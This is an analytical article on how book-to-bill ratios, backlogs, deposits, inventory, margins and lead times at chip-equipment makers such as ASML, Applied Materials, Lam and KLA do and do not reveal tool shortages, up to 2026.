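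The last ratio, for December 2016, was 1.064, based on orders of $1.99 billion and billings of $1.87 billion. In an explanation reproduced by the trade publication Semiconductor Digest (2017), SEMI said that some participants, which it did not name, had changed their reporting because they no longer considered orders "a necessary component of their industry analysis".

Even a few companies that report billings but not orders can distort an industry ratio. Suppose toolmakers together book $100 and bill $100. If a company with a fifth of the market stops reporting its orders but still reports its billings, the ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.80 with no change in demand. SEMI could have removed such companies from both orders and billings, but the ratio would then have covered a smaller and less representative group.

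The American chip industry had already given up a similar ratio for chips. 東's *半導体企業における設備投資に関する実証研究*, an empirical study of investment by chip companies, describes how the Semiconductor Industry Association published the ratio for nearly twenty years and ended it in December 1996. It covered only the American market, which had shrunk from about half of world chip sales to a third. The early estimates came from a few large American companies and often differed from the final ones. The association replaced the ratio with figures for shipments alone, because companies did not report orders by a common standard and their inventory strategies made the order figures fluctuate.

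The Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ) published a separate ratio for Japan's toolmakers, also using three-month averages. CIOL (2008) reported orders of ¥104.7 billion and billings of ¥137.3 billion for April 2008, a ratio of 0.76. SEMI was still referring readers to the Japanese ratio in July 2016, but by the spring of 2024 the monthly release from SEAJ (2024) contained only billings. SEAJ's *Japanese Semiconductor Equipment Industry Posts June 2026 Billings of ¥513,610 million* (2026) still contains only billings, which were 26.9% higher than in June 2025.

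SEMI still compiles monthly billings for North American toolmakers, but it stopped announcing them in press releases in February 2022. Its website still describes a worldwide report with orders for 24 kinds of equipment. That description matches the wording of the December 2016 announcement, which also said that from January 2017 the report would include orders only for packaging and test machines. So neither association publishes a current ratio for wafer fab equipment.

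### The growth benchmark

A book-to-bill ratio above 1 means that bookings exceed billings, so the backlog is growing. This is usually read as demand exceeding supply, which is true only in a narrow sense, because a growing backlog does not necessarily mean that customers are waiting longer.

Suppose orders grow at a yearly rate g and every tool takes L years to deliver. If orders today are O, they were O/(1+g)^L when customers ordered the tools that toolmakers are shipping now. Billings today are therefore O/(1+g)^L, and

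book-to-bill ratio = O ÷ [O/(1+g)^L] = (1+g)^L

With 30% annual growth, the book-to-bill ratio is 1.14 if the lead time is six months and 1.30 if it is one year. The backlog grows in both cases, but shipments grow at the same rate, so customers' waiting time doesn't change. The table gives this benchmark for other combinations of growth and lead time.

| Yearly growth in orders | 3-month lead time | 6-month lead time | 12-month lead time | 18-month lead time |
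|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 1.84 |

Growth here means growth in value. If toolmakers raise prices by 5% a year and invoice each tool at the price agreed a year earlier, the ratio is 1.05 even if the number of tools stays the same.

Fixed thresholds for the book-to-bill ratio don't account for order growth or delivery times. 東 quotes two from Japanese newspapers of 1984, which associated a chip ratio of 1.05 to 1.10 with stable expansion and one of 1.2 to 1.3 with a healthy boom. But a ratio of 1.2 corresponds to growth of 44% a year if delivery takes six months, and only 20% if it takes a year. If orders grew by 45% a year and tools consistently took nine months to deliver, the ratio would be 1.32, so a ratio of 1.3 would not indicate that waits were getting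 longer.

When waits do lengthen, the ratio rises above the benchmark by an amount that one can calculate. Suppose toolmakers fill orders in turn, and the wait for the tools they are shipping gets longer by w years each year. In one year they then work through only 1 − w years' worth of orders, so

book-to-bill ratio = (1+g)^L ÷ (1 − w)

If the wait lengthens by three months over a year, w is 0.25. With 30% growth and a wait that has reached six months, the book-to-bill ratio would then be 1.14/0.75, or 1.52. If the ratio were 1.25 under the same conditions, w would be 1 − 1.14/1.25, or about 0.09, meaning the wait is lengthening by about one month a year. The formula gives the same result whether customers have to wait longer or choose to order earlier.

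Few outsiders know L well, but they can sometimes work out from orders and billings whether waits lengthened. In 2016 the ratio was above 1 in nine months out of twelve, according to YCharts' *SEMI North American Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers Book-to-Bill Ratio* (2017). The averages for March, June, September and December imply orders of $19.9 billion for the year and billings of $18.8 billion, so North American toolmakers' backlog grew by at most about $1.1 billion. Billings were 38% higher in the last quarter of 2016 than in the last quarter of 2015, so waits lengthened only if the backlog grew by more than 38%. That would require a starting backlog below $2.9 billion, or about two months of billings. The starting backlog was probably larger, since assembly alone typically took three to five months in the orders that Cohen and colleagues studied. Waits therefore probably became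 shorter in 2016, even though the ratio was above 1 for most of the year.

The ratio also does not measure how long the queue already is. When orders equal shipments, the ratio is 1.00 whether chipmakers wait two years for tools or less than a week, so it cannot show a shortage that has stopped getting worse.

### How a shortage can lower the ratio

The formulas above assume that toolmakers accept every order, but in a severe shortage they might not. A toolmaker that sells delivery slots two years ahead has to fix a price before it knows what its parts will cost, and it risks angering customers if it delivers late. It may prefer to turn orders away or ask customers to come back when it opens the next year's slots. A chipmaker might then reserve a slot informally, but that wouldn't count as a booking.

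An imaginary toolmaker can ship 100 tools a quarter and caps its backlog at a year's output, or 400 tools. Its customers want 130 new tools every quarter, and it starts with a backlog of 340. In the fourth quarter it is behind schedule and accepts fewer orders to catch up. In the fifth it opens a new plant, raises output to 130 and accepts all the orders it had put off.

| Quarter | Orders accepted | Tools shipped | Backlog at the end | Orders put off so far | Book-to-bill ratio |
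|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 100 | 370 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 130 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 380 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 210 | 130 | 460 | 0 | 1.62 |

The ratio falls from 1.30 to 0.80 while the shortage gets worse, then jumps to its highest level in the quarter when supply improves. Anyone relying on it would have forecast a slump in the fourth quarter and a severe shortage in the fifth.

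A toolmaker's book-to-bill ratio can fall because demand has dropped, or because its order book is full and it is refusing or postponing new orders. The two cases look the same at first but should differ later. In a slump, billings eventually fall as well, and the toolmaker starts to offer discounts and earlier delivery. If the order book is full, billings stay at the limit of what the toolmaker can build, and prices hold or rise. No public series counts refused or postponed orders, so it is hard to know how common they are. Postponement is probably more common than refusal, since a toolmaker has little reason to send a good customer to a competitor.

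### Ratios for 2025 and 2026

The closest figure to a current industry ratio comes from a monthly government survey of 280 Japanese machinery manufacturers. 東 calculated a ratio for chipmaking tools from the survey's data for 1997 to 2014. The newer tables from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) combine chipmaking tools with computers. Orders in this combined category were ¥3.41 trillion from April to June 2026 and sales were ¥2.75 trillion, a ratio of 1.24.

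A single quarter's ratio in this series is nearly useless on its own. The ratio for January to March 2026 was 0.91, and the gap between that quarter and the next was similar in 2025, most likely because many Japanese companies close their accounts in March and hurry to complete sales before then. Over the four quarters to June 2026 the ratio was 1.07, but here too the implied wait got shorter. The backlog at the end of June equalled 14.8 months of the past year's sales, down from 16.0 months a year earlier.

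Computers also seem to account for much of the recent growth. SEAJ's June figure implies that Japanese toolmakers billed about ¥1.54 trillion from April to June, which would be 56% of the category's sales if the two surveys counted the same tools. On that assumption, sales of everything else in the category rose by about 90% in a year, compared with 27% for tools. The ratio for chipmaking equipment alone could therefore be quite different from 1.07.

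Company figures at least avoid that problem. In 2025, the last year in which it published bookings every quarter, ASML took orders of €28.0 billion and had system sales of €24.5 billion, a ratio of 1.14. Its system sales grew by about an eighth that year. To keep the implied wait constant, its backlog would also have had to grow by an eighth, or about €4.5 billion, from €35.9 billion. That would have required a ratio of 1.18. The actual ratio was lower, which fits the fact that ASML's implied wait shortened slightly that year.

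A single company's ratio is more erratic than an industry's, because a handful of customers can change it by signing a few weeks earlier or later. If ASML's customers had signed €2 billion of their 2025 orders in January 2026 instead, its ratio for 2025 would have been 1.06. Shifts in market share also affect a company's ratio. When a chipmaker moves an order for etch tools from Lam to Tokyo Electron, Lam's ratio falls and Tokyo Electron's rises, but a worldwide ratio would stay the same. ASML's ratio covers mainly lithography, where lead times are unusually long, so its benchmark is a poor guide for makers of cleaning or deposition tools.

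A single company's ratio has some advantages over the old industry series. ASML uses one definition of an order throughout, and its ratio always covers the same company. Duplicate orders, which inflate an industry ratio, are also less of a problem for ASML because it has no rival in EUV tools.

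## Orders, backlog and advance payments in toolmakers' reports

There is no industry-wide series for orders, so anyone measuring unfilled demand has to use the toolmakers' own reports, which have also become less informative. ASML stopped publishing quarterly bookings at the start of 2026, and the contract figures from Lam and KLA leave out most of the tools that customers have ordered but not yet received. The remaining figures cover different things, so comparing them across companies without checking the definitions gives badly wrong answers.

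### What each company counts

Applied Materials counts an order when it has an accepted written authorization, which is nearly the same test ASML uses. In its annual report for the year to October 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Applied also counts contracted service and maintenance as backlog, which ASML does not. Of Applied's $15.0 billion backlog, $7.1 billion belonged to the business that sells chipmaking systems and another $7.1 billion to the service business, which at that time also sold some equipment for older fabs.

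Customers can still cancel or delay an order that passes this test. Applied's customers may postpone delivery, or cancel any time before shipment, "subject to possible cancellation penalties". New export rules can also remove orders from the backlog. ASML warns investors about cancellations, delays and export restrictions on systems that customers have already ordered. How firm a backlog is therefore depends on the penalties in each contract.

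Applied expected about 31% of its backlog to take more than 12 months to fill. Much of that was probably service contracts, because the systems backlog was small compared with sales. According to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026), Applied's systems sales rose 64% to nearly $8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, which implies about $4.9 billion a year earlier. At that earlier rate, the $7.1 billion systems backlog in October 2025 equalled a little over four months of sales, roughly the time it takes to assemble a tool. It was also smaller than Applied's systems sales in a single quarter a year later. The backlog was almost no guide to the size of the boom that followed, because customers had not yet placed most of the orders.

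Companies also publish a table of remaining performance obligations, which are contracted sales that they have not yet recognised as revenue. For Lam and KLA, this table covers much less than the full backlog. Lam Research (2025) listed $2.68 billion in June 2025, all of it deferred revenue, meaning amounts that Lam had already billed or received. KLA states that its figure, $1.45 billion in March 2026, equals its contract liabilities, a term that means much the same as deferred revenue. KLA's table therefore omits tools that chipmakers have ordered but KLA has not yet billed for. American accounting rules let companies leave out contracts that they expect to last a year or less, which may explain the omission.

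This figure is too small to be KLA's backlog. KLA's revenue in the year to June 2026 was $13.58 billion, according to I-Connect007, so $1.45 billion is between five and six weeks of sales, an implausibly short queue for machines that take months to build.

| Company | Nearest figure to unfilled orders | How often | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Backlog | Yearly | Systems ordered in writing, until ASML records the sale | €38.8 billion, December 2025 |
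| Applied Materials | Backlog | Yearly | The same, plus contracted service and maintenance | $15.0 billion, October 2025 |
| Lam | Deferred revenue | Quarterly | Amounts billed or received but not yet recorded as sales | $2.43 billion, June 2026 |
| KLA | Contract liabilities | Quarterly | Amounts billed but not yet recorded as sales | $1.45 billion, March 2026 |

### Why ASML stopped publishing bookings

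ASML's net bookings were €2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and €7.1 billion in the fourth. They averaged €4.7 billion a quarter in the first half of 2025, then were €5.4 billion in the third quarter and €13.2 billion in the fourth. That last figure was about twice what analysts had expected and included €7.4 billion for EUV tools. The totals include inflation adjustments, so bookings can rise when ASML reprices an existing order, even if customers order no more machines.

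By then ASML had already decided to stop publishing its bookings. Reuters' *ASML to stop publishing most-closely watched metric* reports that the company considered them too "lumpy" and blamed them for excessive swings in its share price. ASML argued that its sales forecasts are a better guide, because it bases them on discussions with chipmakers about their capacity plans.

Bookings are lumpy mainly because there are so few buyers. Applied and KLA have each reported one customer that accounted for about 19% of revenue. If one customer had placed a fifth of ASML's 2025 orders (€5.6 billion), all in the fourth quarter, and everyone else had ordered at a steady rate, bookings would have been €5.6 billion in each of the first three quarters and €11.2 billion in the fourth. Actual bookings were not far from this. The timing of signatures within the year could therefore explain much of the fourth-quarter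 jump, but not the 48% rise in bookings for the whole year, from €18.9 billion to €28.0 billion.

Low bookings in 2024 wrongly suggested that ASML's sales would slump. In one quarter, bookings fell to €2.6 billion, less than half of the company's average quarterly system sales that year. Bookings for the full year were 13% below system sales. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that system sales then grew 12.4% in 2025 and total sales grew 15.6%.

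ASML's long backlog explains most of this. At the end of 2024 it equalled about 20 months of system sales, so before the weak quarter began, customers had probably already ordered most of the machines that ASML delivered in 2025. The missing orders should therefore have reduced sales mainly in 2026, if at all. But in October 2026 ASML forecast sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for that year, more than a third higher than in 2025.

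The warning was still partly right. ASML sold 327 new and used lithography systems in 2025, down from 418 in 2024. Revenue rose because the average machine was much more expensive. Dassen wrote that demand outside AI was subdued in early 2025, and that sales of older kinds of lithography tool outside China were slightly lower than ASML had expected. A reader would have been right to infer from the weak quarter that chipmakers would buy fewer machines, but probably wrong to infer that ASML would have idle capacity for EUV tools, which matter most for AI chips.

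ASML's claim that its forecasts are a better guide than its bookings has a mixed record. It holds up for 2025, when Dassen described results as in line with guidance, but not for 2026. When ASML reported the record bookings in January, it forecast 2026 sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, and the middle of that range was growth of 12%. Its October forecast implies growth of about 36%. The 48% rise in bookings was higher than that, but closer to it than the January forecast was. Customers have also signed for bookings, while a forecast depends on what managers are willing to promise investors.

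Outsiders can still estimate ASML's yearly bookings by adding system sales to the change in backlog, which ASML now reports once a year. For 2025, this estimate is within about 2% of the bookings ASML reported. If the backlog were €50 billion at the end of 2026 and system sales for the year were €33 billion, the estimate for 2026 bookings would be about €44 billion.

The main loss is timeliness. If chipmakers doubled their orders in February 2026, nobody outside the industry could confirm it from ASML's backlog until early 2027. The fourth quarter also brought a large share of the year's bookings, 38% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. If that pattern continues, the year-end backlog will be somewhat larger than the backlog during most of the year.

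### What to divide the backlog by

ASML's backlog of €38.8 billion equals anything from ten months of sales to nineteen, depending on which sales one uses.

| Divide €38.8 billion by | Amount | Result | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales in 2025 | €32.7 billion | 1.19 years | A rough idea of the backlog's size |
| System sales in 2025 | €24.5 billion | 1.59 years | The wait if ASML kept working at its 2025 pace |
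| Total sales forecast for 2026 | €44–45 billion | 0.87 years | The backlog's size relative to the coming year's business |
| System sales in 2026, estimated | €33 billion | 1.16 years | The wait at the faster pace forecast for 2026 |

The estimate in the last row assumes that service keeps its 2025 share of ASML's sales, which was a quarter.

ASML's backlog excludes service, so dividing it by total sales makes the queue look a quarter shorter than it is. Total sales are the right denominator for Applied, whose backlog includes service. Applied Materials (2025) reported revenue of $28.37 billion for the year to October 2025, so its backlog was 0.53 years of sales. This is not comparable with ASML's 1.19, because that ratio leaves service out of the backlog but counts it in sales.

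Past system sales suit comparisons between years, and they show the size of the backlog relative to a pace ASML has actually achieved. Forecast system sales are better for estimating when a tool ordered at the end of 2025 would arrive, but the estimate is only as accurate as the forecast. The middle of ASML's January range implies system sales of about €27 billion in 2026 and a wait of 17 months, while the October forecast implies 14 months. The estimated wait for the same backlog fell because ASML was able to sell more machines in the year than it had forecast in January.

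At the start of 2026, ASML held about 40% more system orders than it expected to turn into sales that year, so a lack of orders did not limit its January forecast. Either customers had asked for delivery in 2027 or later, or ASML did not expect to build machines any faster. It then raised its forecast by the equivalent of about €6 billion of systems. Some customers may have accepted earlier delivery, ASML may have found ways to build more, or new customers may have ordered machines that it could supply within months. The first two explanations would mean that some chipmakers had wanted their tools sooner than ASML had planned in January.

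None of these ratios includes orders placed during 2026. ASML has said that its capacity will fall short of demand, so the queue has probably grown since the last published backlog.

### Down payments

Down payments should be better evidence than orders of a chipmaker's real demand for tools, because the chipmaker pays them immediately, while an order costs it little unless it cancels. Down payments are weaker evidence if the chipmaker can get the money back.

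Suppose a chipmaker needs one $10 million tool and could order it from two suppliers, keeping whichever arrives first. It expects the second order to bring delivery forward by six weeks, which is worth $1.5 million to it. If cancelling is free, it will place both orders. If each supplier keeps a 20% deposit on cancellation, the duplicate order costs $2 million and is no longer worthwhile. But if the supplier refunds the deposit after a year, the duplicate costs only the interest, about $100,000 at 5%, and the chipmaker will again place both orders. Large refundable deposits would therefore be weak evidence of how many tools chipmakers need, though they would indicate how much cash chipmakers have.

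Lam's deferred revenue is the most frequently quoted public figure for advance payments, but it is an upper limit because it also includes other amounts that Lam has not yet recorded as sales, such as those for tools it has shipped but customers have not accepted. Lam Research (2026) leaves tools shipped to Japan out of deferred revenue and keeps them in inventory, because customers there take ownership only on acceptance.

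| End of | Lam's deferred revenue |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | $1.55 billion |
| June 2025 | $2.68 billion |
| September 2025 | $2.77 billion |
| December 2025 | $2.25 billion |
| March 2026 | $2.22 billion |
| June 2026 | $2.43 billion |

The 73% rise in the year to June 2025 came before the boom of 2026, as one would expect if worried customers were paying to secure their tools. But in the three months after its September 2025 peak, the balance fell by half a billion dollars, according to Lam Research, just as chipmakers were raising their plans. The June 2026 balance was 9% lower than a year earlier. It equaled less than four weeks of sales at the pace of Lam's September 2026 quarter, when revenue was $8.2 billion. The June 2025 balance had equaled more than seven weeks of sales at that year's average pace.

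KLA reports customer deposits separately, which makes them a cleaner measure. They fell even more, by 35%, from $643 million in June 2025 to $421 million in March 2026. Over the same period KLA's quarterly revenue rose 8%, and by October it was forecasting revenue of $4.7 billion for the December quarter, 38% more than in the March quarter.

The most likely explanation is that the biggest chipmakers don't usually pay in advance. KLA's standard terms require 70% to 90% of the price within 30 to 60 days after shipment and the rest after acceptance. KLA also generally asks customers for little or no collateral, according to its *Annual report* for the year to June 2026. Deposits therefore probably come mostly from newer or financially weaker buyers, so total deposits can fall when established chipmakers buy a larger share of the tools. KLA's sales by region fit this explanation. In the March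 quarter, its sales to China, which has many newer chipmakers, were 27% below the average of the previous two quarters. Its sales to Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, were 80% higher than a year earlier.

A jump in deposits is still a sign that tools may be getting harder to get, especially if it comes from large chipmakers that normally pay after delivery. It would mean that these chipmakers had lost some bargaining power, which buyers that each provide a fifth of a toolmaker's revenue don't lose easily. A fall in deposits is much weaker evidence that tools are becoming easier to get.

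### Inventory

A toolmaker's inventory can help distinguish a shortage of orders from a shortage of parts. Finished tools pile up when demand is weak, while half-built ones pile up when a component is missing. Both kinds of inventory also grow as a company gets bigger, so the table shows each kind for KLA divided by the company's cost of sales per day in the latest quarter.

| KLA's inventory | June 2025 | March 2026 | Days of sales, June 2025 | Days of sales, March 2026 |
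|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $1,492 million | $1,648 million | 112 | 113 |
| Partly built tools | $834 million | $930 million | 63 | 64 |
| Finished goods | $286 million | $256 million | 22 | 18 |

KLA's finished goods fell relative to sales, which suggests that customers were taking tools as soon as they were ready. Its partly built tools barely changed relative to sales, so KLA had no visible problem with missing parts by March 2026. Six months later, there were reports that toolmakers faced waits of up to 40 months for some components. A build-up of partly built tools in KLA's next few reports would be a sign that those waits were delaying its deliveries.

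Raw materials are harder to interpret. A toolmaker might hold more parts because it expects to grow, because it is hoarding scarce ones, or because sales have disappointed. Rising inventory can also include tools that have already been sold. In September 2025, Lam expected to earn about $131 million from tools that Japanese customers already had but that it still counted as inventory.

### Gross margins and prices

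If chipmakers want more tools than toolmakers can build, toolmakers can charge more. Few publish their prices, so analysts look at gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and servicing the product. If a company with gross margin m raises its prices by a fraction x and its costs stay the same, then

new margin = 1 − (1 − m) ÷ (1 + x)

ASML's gross margin rose from 51.3% in 2024 to 52.8% in 2025. By this formula, a 3.2% price increase would have been enough to produce that rise. But system sales per lithography machine rose 44% in the same year, from about €52 million to €75 million, mainly because ASML sold fewer of its cheaper machines. The mix of machines changed so much that nobody could detect a 3% price increase from the margin alone.

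New products are the main rival explanation for a rising margin, because toolmakers can charge more for a better machine even when tools are plentiful. Suppose a tool costs $5 million to make, sells for $10 million and processes 100 wafers an hour. If the toolmaker raises the price to $11 million in a shortage, its margin goes from 50% to about 55%. If it instead introduces a new model that costs $6.3 million to make, sells for $14 million and processes 150 wafers an hour, the margin on that model is also 55%. The margins are the same even though the chipmaker pays 10% more per unit of capacity in the shortage and 7% less with the new model.

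Margins can also fall in a boom. KLA's fell from 61.6% in the March quarter of 2025 to 61.1% a year later, although revenue rose 11%. Higher volume added half a percentage point by spreading fixed costs over more sales, but a less profitable mix of products cancelled that gain. Other causes included tariffs and higher installation and warranty costs. KLA also expects to keep paying more for DRAM, which it uses in the computers that process its tools' images, because the AI boom that increases its orders has also made memory scarce.

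Price increases also take time to reach margins. Toolmakers usually agree the price when the customer orders, so an increase affects the margin only when the tool ships, which at ASML can be more than a year later. In January 2026, ASML forecast a gross margin of 51% to 53% for the year, about the same as in 2025, even though it had just taken record orders. ASML may also have chosen to charge less than a shortage would allow, because it sells to the same few chipmakers year after year and might prefer a longer queue to angry customers. A flat margin is therefore weak evidence against a shortage.

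The price of an unchanged model would be much better evidence, because it removes the effect of new products. For that reason, Applied's statement in August 2026 that it had raised prices on existing products as well as new ones is more informative than a change in its overall margin would be. Even then, a toolmaker might only be passing on higher parts costs. Passing on exactly the extra cost would lower its margin slightly, since the same profit would be a smaller share of a higher price. If the price of an existing tool and the margin on it both rise, costs are not the explanation, and scarcity becomes the most likely one.

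## Lead times and toolmakers' statements about what limits deliveries

Order books and prices are only indirect signs of a tool shortage. The lead time, or the wait between ordering a tool and receiving it, is a more direct sign, but nobody publishes a regular series. Outsiders have to rely on scattered reports of delivery times and on toolmakers' statements about what is limiting deliveries. In January 2026 toolmakers cited a lack of cleanrooms, but in October they cited a coming shortage of ASML's own machines.

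### How lead times become public

Executives sometimes mention a lead time on an earnings call. Trade reporters report others, such as the longer delivery times that led Samsung and SK Hynix in July 2026 to consider ordering earlier. Investment banks and research firms also survey purchasing managers, but mostly for paying clients, so everyone else gets the results second-hand. Long waits are more likely to become public than short ones because on-time deliveries are less newsworthy.

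Published lead times can also measure different things. Suppose a chipmaker orders a tool on 1 January and the toolmaker promises it for 1 September. A late part delays completion until 1 October. The chipmaker's building isn't ready, so the tool doesn't arrive until 1 December, and the chipmaker accepts it on 1 March after trials. The lead time is 8 months if measured to the promised date, 9 to completion, 11 to arrival and 14 to acceptance.

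| Measure | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Quoted when the chipmaker orders | 8 months |
| Order to ready to ship | 9 months |
| Order to delivery | 11 months |
| Order to acceptance | 14 months |

The late building added two months to the delivery time even though tools were no scarcer, so only the nine months show how fast the toolmaker and its suppliers worked.

Lead times also depend on the starting date, which is usually when the chipmaker signs the purchase order. A chipmaker may share its forecast two years before delivery but sign the order only six months before. The lead time is then six months, though the toolmaker has been planning for that tool much longer. As chipmakers share longer forecasts, measured lead times can shorten even while toolmakers' capacity is filling up.

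Quoted and achieved lead times differ when the queue is growing or shrinking. The toolmaker in the earlier example ships 100 tools a quarter and starts with a backlog of 300. If orders rise to 120 a quarter, the wait for a tool ordered after s quarters is 3 + 0.2s quarters. After a year, a new customer should expect to wait 3.8 quarters, or about 11 months. A customer who receives a tool that same day ordered it when s + 3 + 0.2s = 4, which gives s = 0.83 and a wait of about nine and a half months. Achieved lead times therefore lag behind a worsening shortage and stay high for a while after it eases. Quotes for new orders reflect current conditions better, provided the toolmaker usually delivers on time.

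Headlines tend to give the longest wait. If eight tools out of ten take six months, one takes ten and one takes 22, the average is eight months, but a reporter can truthfully write "up to 22 months". The 40-month waits for components that made news in September 2026 were also a maximum. An average can also mislead, because some chipmakers pay for faster delivery, which delays deliveries to the others.

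A toolmaker's statement that a year is sold out can be more useful than any of these figures. In July 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company was "close to being fully covered with orders" for 2027 for its standard (low-NA) EUV tools (ASML (2026)). A chipmaker that hadn't already ordered would probably have had to wait until 2028, at least 17 months. By October, some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). An order signed that month for 2029 would have a lead time of more than two years, but that wouldn't indicate a shortage if the chipmaker's building won't open until then.

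### The limits toolmakers named in 2026

Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* listed cleanroom space among the risks from Lam's quarterly call in October 2025. On 28 January 2026, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, forecast WFE spending of about $135 billion for the year. He said growth was "constrained by a shortage of available clean room space", according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. He expected the shortage to last until many of the newly announced fabs opened, in 2027, 2028 and beyond.

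On the same call, Tim Arcuri of the bank UBS suggested that the lack of space was costing toolmakers about $15 billion. He reasoned that if chipmakers spent their normal share of chip revenue on tools, WFE would be about $150 billion. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, declined to give a number, saying that customers' plans were "somewhat fluid" as they looked for more space. Arcuri's method is crude because chip revenue rises with prices in a shortage, and a memory maker that charges twice as much for the same chips doesn't need twice as many tools.

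In February, Applied Materials, like Lam, described customers' cleanroom space as "a key factor pacing the rate of investment" (*Q1 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The company forecast growth of more than 20% for its chipmaking systems business in 2026 and said it was well placed to meet rising demand. Both toolmakers expected spending to be concentrated in the second half of the year.

The limit on deliveries then eased. In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company had raised output enough to supply the extra machines chipmakers wanted that year. Lam raised its estimate of wafer fab equipment spending to the low $150 billion range the same month, and Archer said customers were securing tools "to fill the incremental clean room space as it comes online" (StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a bilingual transcript). In August, Applied Materials told investors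 that customers had "found new ways to address cleanroom space constraints" and wanted significantly more deliveries than before.

Chipmakers can install more tools without a new building. They can replace or upgrade tools on existing lines. Lam's sales of tools for NAND memory more than doubled in one quarter as memory makers did this to make chips with more layers. Chipmakers can also reassign floor space from one product to another, as Archer said some had done for DRAM, NAND and advanced packaging, or use smaller tools. Applied sells a machine for growing crystal layers in DRAM that takes up 20% less floor space than its predecessor, so 25% more of them fit in the same area.

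In October the toolmakers named additional limits. ASML said on the 14th that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". A week later Lam warned that cleanrooms and some components could hold the industry back. In November, *Applied Materials meldet Rekordumsatz von 10,4 Mrd. Dollar* (Dobler, 2026) described cleanrooms as still slowing Applied's business.

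These statements could easily all be right, because they concern different periods. Lam and Applied were mostly explaining why chipmakers could not install more tools in 2026, while ASML was describing the following two years, when many new buildings should open.

Toolmakers' statements about a chip shortage can also be mistaken for statements about a tool shortage. ASML's Fouquet said in April that "demand for chips is outpacing supply", according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders*. Applied made a similar remark about chips in November, according to *Applied Materials Says Chip Demand Remains “Much Higher Than Supply”* (Ehsan, 2026). A chip shortage gives chipmakers a reason to want tools, but it can occur whether tools, parts or cleanrooms are the limit. ASML's October statement was about its machines, so it is much better evidence of tight tool supply.

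### Telling the limits apart

Each limit should leave different traces in orders, delivery times and inventory.

| What limits deliveries | Orders | Waits | Toolmakers' inventory | Chipmakers' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers' plants and staff | Backlog grows faster than shipments, unless toolmakers put orders off | Toolmakers quote later dates for new orders | Finished tools leave at once | They have empty cleanrooms and pay extra for early delivery |
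| Parts | The same | Toolmakers also miss dates they have already promised | Half-built tools pile up | They receive some kinds of tool on time and wait for others |
| Cleanrooms | Chipmakers order later or ask for later delivery | Toolmakers can deliver sooner than chipmakers can accept | Finished tools may pile up | They run existing fabs at full capacity, upgrade old tools and spend heavily on construction |
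| Demand | Orders fall below shipments and cancellations rise | Waits shorten | Finished tools pile up | They run fabs below capacity and postpone new buildings |

The best clue to what limits deliveries is which company asks to change the delivery date. A chipmaker that asks for a later date probably lacks space or no longer wants the tool, while a toolmaker that asks for one lacks capacity or parts. Outsiders rarely see these requests, but they can often find out whether a finished fab is empty.

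Most signs from the first half of 2026 are consistent with a shortage of cleanroom space limiting tool deliveries. Applied reported that most fabs for leading-edge logic and DRAM were running at full capacity, so weak demand was not the cause. Lam's revenue rose 22% between the June and September quarters, so its plants don't seem to have been the limit either. KLA's stock of finished tools was not growing in March, so chipmakers short of space had probably delayed their orders rather than left finished tools with KLA.

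Spending also shifted towards the second half, as Lam and Applied had predicted. If fourth-quarter billings merely match the third quarter's, the second half will account for 56% of the year's total. This is only weak confirmation, because sales in a fast-growing market are always higher in the second half.

Strong sales of upgrades at Lam and ASML could mean either that chipmakers lacked room for new tools or that they had room but couldn't get the tools. Lam's gross margin rose from 49.9% to 52% in the June quarter, which the company attributed partly to price increases. Tools may have been getting scarcer by then, even though cleanroom space was still the main limit.

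The size of the cleanroom shortage in January is less certain. By July, Lam's WFE estimate was above the $150 billion that Arcuri had thought chipmakers would spend if they had enough cleanroom space. Applied's expected growth in systems sales rose from more than 20% in February to more than 40% in November, according to Morningstar, which means about a sixth more equipment than Applied had first expected to sell. Either demand grew a great deal during the year or cleanroom space limited sales less than the toolmakers had thought. Bettinger's remark about fluid plans suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

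### How a cleanroom shortage can hide a tool shortage

Cleanroom space adds a term to the earlier formula for spending. Let W be the value of the tools that chipmakers would like to install in a year if they had unlimited space, C the value their cleanrooms can take, and K the value toolmakers can deliver. Then

spending = min(W, C, K)

and tools are tight when both W and C are greater than K. While C is the smallest, a lack of space keeps tools from being tight. Once new buildings open, C can jump past K. The table shows this for two imaginary years, in billions of dollars.

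| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New demand for tools | 180 | 180 |
| Demand postponed from the year before | 0 | 45 |
| Total wanted (W) | 180 | 225 |
| Tools that cleanrooms can take (C) | 135 | 210 |
| Tools that toolmakers can deliver (K) | 150 | 180 |
| Spending | 135 | 180 |
| Toolmakers' idle capacity | 15 | 0 |
| Tools missing from finished cleanrooms | 0 | 30 |

In the first year, a tenth of toolmakers' capacity is idle, and their executives can truthfully say that a lack of cleanroom space is limiting deliveries. In the second year, toolmakers deliver a third more equipment, yet chipmakers have $30 billion worth of empty floor space. This shortage appears even though new demand hasn't grown, because chipmakers want the tools they postponed and the new ones in the same year.

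A toolmaker that looked only at its first-year orders would have had no reason to expand. If no toolmaker had expanded, K would have stayed at 150 and the second-year gap would have been $60 billion. The rolling eight-quarter forecasts that Applied now receives matter so much because they can show demand that a lack of buildings keeps out of the order book.

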